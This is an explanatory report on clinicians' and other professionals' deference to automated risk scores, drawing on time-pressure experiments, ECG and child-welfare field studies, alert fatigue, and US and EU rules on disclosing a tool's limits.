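Participants changed their answers more often after a shorter look. Much of the increase probably reflects their lower initial accuracy, which led to more disagreements with a system that was usually right. The system also raised their accuracy most after the shortest look, when they had the most room to improve.

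When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level with two seconds of viewing, 45% with five and 31% with ten. The pattern fits the prediction that hurried people accept more errors, but the differences were not significant (P = 0.29).

The experiment was unlikely to settle the question because the system made only two errors at each viewing time, so each participant could score only 0%, 50% or 100% on the pairs it got wrong. I roughly estimate the margin of error on the difference between two viewing times at about 7 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a substantial effect. Adding errors to the same set of photographs would have made the system less accurate and given participants a reason to distrust it. The researchers would have needed 130 pairs per viewing time, or 390 in all, to include ten errors at each without changing the system's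 accuracy.

Hua and colleagues truthfully told all participants that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants were right 65% of the time on their own, and their final accuracy was 79%, much lower than if they had always followed the system. The published figures imply that they switched to the system's answer in about half of the disagreements where it was right and about two fifths of those where it was wrong. Being told the system's accuracy evidently did not teach them when to defer. Since all participants were told, the experiment cannot show whether the information changed their behaviour.

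### Where hurry did not increase reliance

Rosbach and colleagues cite luggage-screening experiments by Rieger and Manzey (2022) as evidence that people rely less on an automated aid when time is short. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. When the aid gave its advice before the inspection, the shorter limit lowered accuracy both with and without the aid. When the advice came after the inspection, the shorter limit harmed only those who worked without the aid.

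These results concern accuracy, and a fall in accuracy does not prove that people deferred less. But some participants had a highly reliable aid. If they had relied on it much more when hurried, their accuracy should have held up, and in the first experiment it did not. Perhaps participants had to divide the same few seconds between the early advice and the X-ray. That explanation fits the pathology experiment less well, because those participants also had to read the AI's output before the screen blurred, and they seem to have given it more weight.

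Rieger and Manzey also had participants search for target letters in a simulated medical display, in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. Hua and colleagues describe a medical search experiment, apparently this one, in which participants with an aid searched the images less under time pressure, a sign that they relied more on the aid.

In a simulated missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that participants called on the automation significantly more often under time pressure, without a significant change in how they solved the problem. This is evidence that time pressure does not always stop people from consulting an aid, though consulting an aid is not the same as accepting its answer.

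Following an automated aid more often can also improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes research by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time often ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the aid and matched or exceeded its accuracy. Following an unreliable score as often would lead to more mistakes.

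### Prescribing under mental load

Goddard intended to test how time pressure affects general practitioners in Britain but dropped that part because too few responded. Goddard's thesis provides no evidence on time pressure, although it shows how often clinicians accepted wrong advice. Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMPs Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019) describes a 2014 article by Goddard that has the same design and probably reports the same experiment.

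Twenty-six doctors each wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients, then saw advice and could change their prescriptions. The advice was right in 70% of cases. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, because they corrected a wrong prescription in 13.1% of cases and abandoned a correct one in 5.2%.

The doctors abandoned a correct answer for wrong advice in only 5.2% of cases, partly because they had few chances to do so. They were right at first in about half of the cases, and the advice was wrong in 30%, so only about 15% of cases combined a correct first answer with wrong advice. They gave up the correct answer in roughly a third of those. They accepted right advice in nearly two fifths of the cases where it could have corrected them, so they barely distinguished good advice from bad. The doctors' confidence, the difficulty of the case and their trust in this particular tool influenced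 how often they switched. Time pressure could plausibly affect switching by changing how confident doctors are in their own answers.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* tested two other sources of mental load, complex tasks and interruptions. Both are common on a ward, but they differ from working to a deadline. A later analysis by the same group examined how medical students in their last two years checked prescriptions. In both simple and complex cases, fewer students opened the relevant drug references when the software gave wrong advice than when they had no software. Students who spent less of their time on the references made more errors.

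That finding supports the claim that less checking goes with more errors, which is one step in the argument that time pressure does harm. But the students also checked less in simple cases, so limited mental capacity cannot be the whole explanation. Some people may stop checking because they think the software has done it for them, and extra time alone would not help them.

### Testing a warning under time pressure

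None of these experiments varied both a warning and the time available, and Rosbach and colleagues leave it to future research to find ways of reducing deference under time pressure. The separate effects can be added together only if a warning works equally well with and without time pressure. In that case, if a warning makes doctors follow wrong scores 20 percentage points less often, and hurry makes them follow wrong scores 10 points more often, warned doctors in a hurry would follow wrong scores 10 points less often than unwarned doctors with time.

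A warning that prompts a doctor to check a patient's blood tests will achieve little if she has no time to open them. A hurried doctor may instead use the warning as a quick reason to ignore the score altogether. Her deference would then fall sharply, but she would reject correct scores along with wrong ones.

A trial could tell these possibilities apart by assigning clinicians to four groups, with or without a warning and with or without time pressure. The invented results below are for 100 cases in which the clinician and the score disagree, with the score right in 70 of them.

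| Group | Follows right scores | Follows wrong scores | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough time, no warning | 85% | 60% | 59.5 + 12 = 71.5 |
| Enough time, warning | 80% | 35% | 56 + 19.5 = 75.5 |
| Hurried, no warning | 90% | 75% | 63 + 7.5 = 70.5 |
| Hurried, warning | 70% | 65% | 49 + 10.5 = 59.5 |

The warning leads to 4 more correct decisions when clinicians have enough time, but 11 fewer when they are under time pressure. Researchers who tested only the two groups with enough time would recommend the warning. Measuring only deference in all four groups would be even more misleading, because the warning reduces how often clinicians follow the score overall by 11 points with enough time and by 17 points under pressure, so it would seem to work better under pressure.

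The main result would be the difference between the warning's effect with enough time and its effect under time pressure, measured separately for right and wrong scores. To detect this difference, the trial would need about four times as many clinicians as a two-group trial would need to detect a warning effect of the same size. In the example, the warning lowers the rate at which clinicians follow wrong scores by 25 points with enough time and by 10 under pressure. If each clinician judged ten wrong scores, a trial would need around 350 clinicians to have a good chance of detecting that 15-point difference.

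The researchers could manage with perhaps 100 clinicians if each worked both with and without time pressure, in random order, and judged ten wrong scores in each condition. (Both estimates assume moderate differences between clinicians.) They should still use separate groups to test the warning, because clinicians cannot forget it once they have read it. They would also need to include enough correct scores to keep the system's accuracy realistic, which would make the sessions long.

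The time pressure in the trial should resemble that of a ward. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists normally have a pile of specimens to get through, not a countdown for each one, and Hua and colleagues cite evidence that a deadline for the whole task can harm performance more than a limit on each item. Clinicians in the trial could work through a queue of patients before a fixed deadline, and could choose to spend some of that time ordering a test or returning to an earlier case. The researchers could then see whether a warning makes hurried clinicians check the doubtful scores, and which patients wait longer as a result.

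## Warnings in clinical practice and in law

Nobody appears to have tested, in a working hospital, whether clinicians defer less to a risk score when it comes with a warning. In the field evidence, researchers looked back at tools in ordinary use and counted how many of their mistakes professionals had accepted. Some of these professionals were probably given a warning and others were not, but no study varied the warning.

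### Heart tracings marked "unconfirmed"

An electrocardiogram (ECG) machine records the heart's electrical activity and prints a computer's reading of the tracing, such as "atrial fibrillation", an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Many machines mark the reading "unconfirmed" or "preliminary" until a physician signs it. *I was reading EKGs on the system and came across this one*, a post on Dr. Smith's ECG Blog, shows a tracing with the words "Preliminary result" above a reading of normal rhythm, although the patient had atrial flutter, a disorder related to fibrillation. The label is only a general warning about reliability, because it appears on right and wrong readings alike and gives no error rate.

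Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, reread 2,298 tracings from 1,085 patients that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation. The computer was wrong on 442 tracings (19%), which came from 382 patients. For 92 of those patients (24%), the physician who had ordered the tracing did not correct the error, and the patient's care changed as a result. Thirty-nine patients started unnecessary treatment, including anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. Ninety had unnecessary tests, and 43 received a final diagnosis of intermittent atrial fibrillation based on the wrong reading.

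If these printouts carried the usual standing caution, physicians deferred to the readings a good deal despite it. But the study cannot show what effect the caution had, because it had no comparison group of physicians who saw the same readings without one. Physicians caught the error for about three quarters of the patients, and without the caution they might have caught it for half, or for just as many.

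Primary care doctors in Sweden missed more of the errors. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, checked electrocardiograms from 988 patients that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation or flutter. The computer was wrong on 89. The doctor's own interpretation was on file for 77 of these, and in 36 (47%) the doctor had accepted the computer's mistake. Twelve patients started anticoagulants because of a wrong diagnosis, though none had a major bleed on record. The table adds a hospital study by Bae, Lee and colleagues (2012), *Erroneous Computer Electrocardiogram Interpretation of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, with the rates that Lindow and colleagues give for it.

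| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Wrong readings left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

The studies counted errors in slightly different ways and used different software, so the gaps are only approximate. Differences in skill at reading tracings probably explain part of the gaps. In nine of the Swedish cases someone asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time.

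Doctors sometimes misread difficult tracings on their own, so failing to correct a computer's error is not always deference. A randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, which Lindow and colleagues summarise, separated the two by having internal medicine residents read tracings with and without the computer's interpretation. When the computer was wrong, the residents were correct 57% of the time without its interpretation and 48% of the time with it. So of every 52 mistakes they made after seeing the wrong interpretation, they would have made about 43 anyway.

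When the computer was right, its reading raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%. At those rates, the readings help on average if more than about 38% of them are right, and at least 81% of the atrial fibrillation readings in the three field studies were right. A label that persuaded residents to ignore every reading would have led to fewer correct diagnoses overall.

The Swedish figures suggest that a warning on atrial flutter readings alone would be more useful than "unconfirmed" on every tracing. The computer was wrong in 34% of its flutter readings but in only 7% of its atrial fibrillation readings. Sending all 80 flutter readings to a specialist would have caught 27 of the 89 errors by rechecking 8% of the tracings. A label on all 988 would have cast doubt on ten correct readings for every wrong one. Nobody has tested the narrower warning either, but it would at least show doctors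 which readings are more likely to be wrong.

### A miscalculated risk score in Allegheny County

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used a faulty score for months, apparently without knowing about the fault. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined their decisions in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. The workers take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate, or "screen in", each case. In August 2016 the county began showing them a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. When the estimate for removal reached 18, the screen also showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

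Because of a fault, the database queries behind the score sometimes returned zeros instead of a family's real history. Most scores were unaffected or nearly so, but some were far too low and others too high. The researchers calculated the correct score for each case and compared it with the one the worker had seen.

Workers overrode the mandatory label in 34% of all cases that had it, and in 43% of the cases that should not have had it. The difference points towards appropriate reliance, but it is modest, and workers still screened in 57% of the wrongly labelled cases.

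The workers did better with scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in nearly 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have had the mandatory label were about equally likely to be investigated whatever score was displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low. The investigators who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. The workers had evidently noticed something about the families, rather than matching the correct score by chance.

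The workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was still correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, and they question whether workers who had only ever known the score would do as well. The software did not display the inputs it had used. Displaying them might have exposed the fault, or it might have discouraged workers from opening the original records.

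Workers changed their behaviour when the score was introduced. They had screened in 58% of the cases that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%, so they cannot all have been ignoring the score. But a worker who never looked at it would also have overridden many wrong scores by judging from the call and the records. The study cannot establish how much of the 43% came from workers who weighed the score and rejected it, and how much from workers who paid it little attention.

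The county had issued no warning, and its workers still overrode 43% of the wrong scores. If a hospital announced a fault in its sepsis score and doctors then overrode 43% of the wrong alerts, that rate alone would not show that the announcement had helped. The hospital would also need to know the override rate from before the announcement.

A doctor given a doubtful sepsis score is in some ways closer to the Allegheny workers than to the Swedish doctors, because the pulse, temperature and blood tests behind the score are in the patient's record and she knows how to interpret them. A primary care doctor who doubts an ECG reading has the whole tracing but may lack the skill to read it.

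### Whether a repeated warning keeps its effect

Clinicians tend to respond less as alerts accumulate, especially when the alerts seldom matter. This tendency, called alert fatigue, can also weaken a caution that appears on every printout or alert. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) found average override rates for medication alerts between 46% and 96%.

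Clinicians who override most alerts may still be reading them. Across the studies in the same review, experts judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Many of the alerts were not worth following, and a clinician who read each one carefully would also have dismissed most of them.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) looked for fatigue more directly in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, which studied 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit. It fell by a further 10% for every 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient. But clinicians' response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

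These results suggest that crowding and repetition reduce a message's effect faster than its age does. If clinicians accept 40% of reminders that appear alone, a 30% relative drop for each extra reminder would lower acceptance to 28% with one more on the screen and 14% with three more. The study was observational, so differences between patients may explain some of the decline. A patient whose visit triggers four reminders probably has more urgent problems than any the reminders address.

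With risk scores, the more likely problem is repeating a caution for the same patient. If every new sepsis alert carried one, a doctor would see the same sentence about the same patient several times in a shift. A hospital could show the caution once per patient and repeat it only when something relevant changed, such as a missing blood count.

The comparison with reminders is imperfect. A clinician can soon see whether an action prompted by a reminder made sense, but she may never learn whether she was right to change her judgement after a warning that a score is unreliable. In one of the tissue-classification experiments, the benefit of a general caution did not fade significantly over 60 samples, but the participants were laypeople in a single session rather than clinicians working on a ward for a year.

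Alert fatigue also reduces deference to the score. If doctors already dismiss nine alerts out of ten, a warning can lower the share they follow by at most 10 percentage points. The alerts they still follow may well be the ones they have good reason to follow.

### What the rules require

American and European regulators have adopted rules on how developers and hospitals must handle a tool's limits, but most of the information about those limits goes to people other than the bedside clinician.

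| Rule | Who receives the information | Does it reach the clinician at the moment of decision? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US certification rule (HTI-1) | Selected users at the hospital | Only if she has access and opens it | Requirement ends on 28 December |
| Section 1557 (US) | No named recipient; the hospital must look for the risk itself | Only if the hospital chooses to warn her | In force |
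| FDA guidance on decision-support software | The clinician who uses the software | Partly, through the display or the labelling | In use, but not binding |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | The hospital, through instructions for use | Not necessarily | Postponed |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The staff who oversee the system | Partly, through the system's design and their training | Postponed |

### The US certification rule and its withdrawal

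The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards that American health-record software must meet for certification. Its HTI-1 rule required developers to supply "source attributes", which are facts about how a decision-support tool works and how well. Healthcare Dive reported that these included the tool's proper use, its known risks and how the developer maintained it. To stay certified, developers had to meet the new standard by 31 December 2024, according to ONC's *Overview and Key Dates* (2024).

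ONC said in its *HTI-1 Final Rule* that it wanted clinical users to be able to assess an algorithm's fairness and validity. But the law firm Hooper Lundy pointed out that developers could limit access to the information to a set of identified users. A hospital could therefore have had the information while some of its doctors could not open it. Even doctors with access had to look for it, since HTI-1 did not require a caution beside the score.

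ONC proposed to withdraw the requirement in December 2025, within a year of the first installations. In the proposed rule (Federal Register, 2025), the agency wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed a source attribute. It also wrote that, according to developers, most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use this information during care.

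That statement is the closest available evidence on how often clinicians open such disclosures, and it is weak. ONC reported an absence of public evidence that clinicians open them, which does not show that none do. Software vendors could probably produce a count from their own logs, but none appears to have published one. The developers who described clinicians as too busy also wanted the requirement removed. Their description is still plausible, because clinicians in the suicide-screening trial seldom acted on a small icon, which is easier to reach than a page of technical details.

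Source attributes could also have helped patients by leading hospitals to buy better tools, even if no clinician ever opened them. ONC expected this when it wrote HTI-1, and estimated that more accurate sepsis models would save up to $3 billion over ten years. The agency later said in the Federal Register that it had found no evidence or published research showing that the requirement had improved how hospitals evaluate and use AI. The software had been in use for only about a year by then, which left little time for research to appear.

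The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support standard as it was, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI tools without standardised information. ONC dropped more than half of the removals it had proposed for other standards but went ahead with this one. It published the final rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Final Rule* presents the changes as a way to cut developers' compliance costs.

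From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or let users see and edit them. ONC also removed the duty to analyse and reduce the risks of predictive tools, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. Developers may keep the information in their products, but a hospital that wants to be sure of getting it will have to negotiate a contract, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). ONC has said it may return to AI oversight in a later rule.

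### Discrimination and device law in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation applies this ban to the tools that hospitals and other providers use to support decisions about patient care. Since May 2025, it has also required providers to make reasonable efforts to find out which of these tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. National Law Review advises developers of predictive tools to check their remaining duties under non-discrimination law once HTI-5 takes effect.

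A hospital could meet the duty by warning its clinicians, but it could also replace the tool or change how it uses the score. The duty's focus on inputs also means that hospitals can miss biased tools. The care-management algorithm that understated illness in Black patients did not use race as an input, so a hospital that only looked for race among the inputs would have passed it. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a tool, but somebody has to discover the problem before the ban can be enforced.

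The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, such software can be exempt if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely primarily on them. In 2022 guidance, the FDA linked this test to automation bias, arguing that people are more likely to over-rely on software when they must act urgently, because they have too little time to consider other information. It therefore treated software for time-critical decisions, such as a sepsis alarm, as a device.

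The experiment with hurried pathologists offers only suggestive support for the FDA's view of urgency. Heatmaps did little to protect hospital clinicians from a biased model, which casts doubt on the FDA's other assumption, that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will not over-rely on it.

The FDA's 2022 guidance came closer than any other American rule to putting a warning in front of the clinician. It recommended that software outside device regulation describe its data, logic and test results in plain language, and point out missing or unexpected values for the patient in question, which is a case-level signal. If a sepsis alarm counts as a device, its limits are described in the labelling, which a doctor is unlikely to read during a shift. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 and eased its approach to some software that offers a single recommendation, though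 neither version is legally binding.

### The EU AI Act

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to give instructions for use to the deployer, which for a sepsis score would be the hospital. The instructions must include the system's accuracy, the known circumstances in which it may cause harm and, where appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people. A hospital should therefore receive the information needed to write both a reliability warning and a disparity warning, but Article 13 does not require anyone to show either warning beside the score.

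Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand its limits, override its output and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Another article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the doctor who reads the score is the overseer, a warning could reach her through her training or the display, but she may receive no warning if a committee oversees the system instead.

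Staying aware of one's own automation bias is hard, since doctors' accounts of how much they defer are unreliable. The AI Act leaves providers and hospitals to find a display or course that makes clinicians aware of this bias, but experiments so far have shown few methods to work.

None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act itself lists as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Many clinical risk scores count as medical devices, so European hospitals may not have a legal right to these instructions until August 2028.
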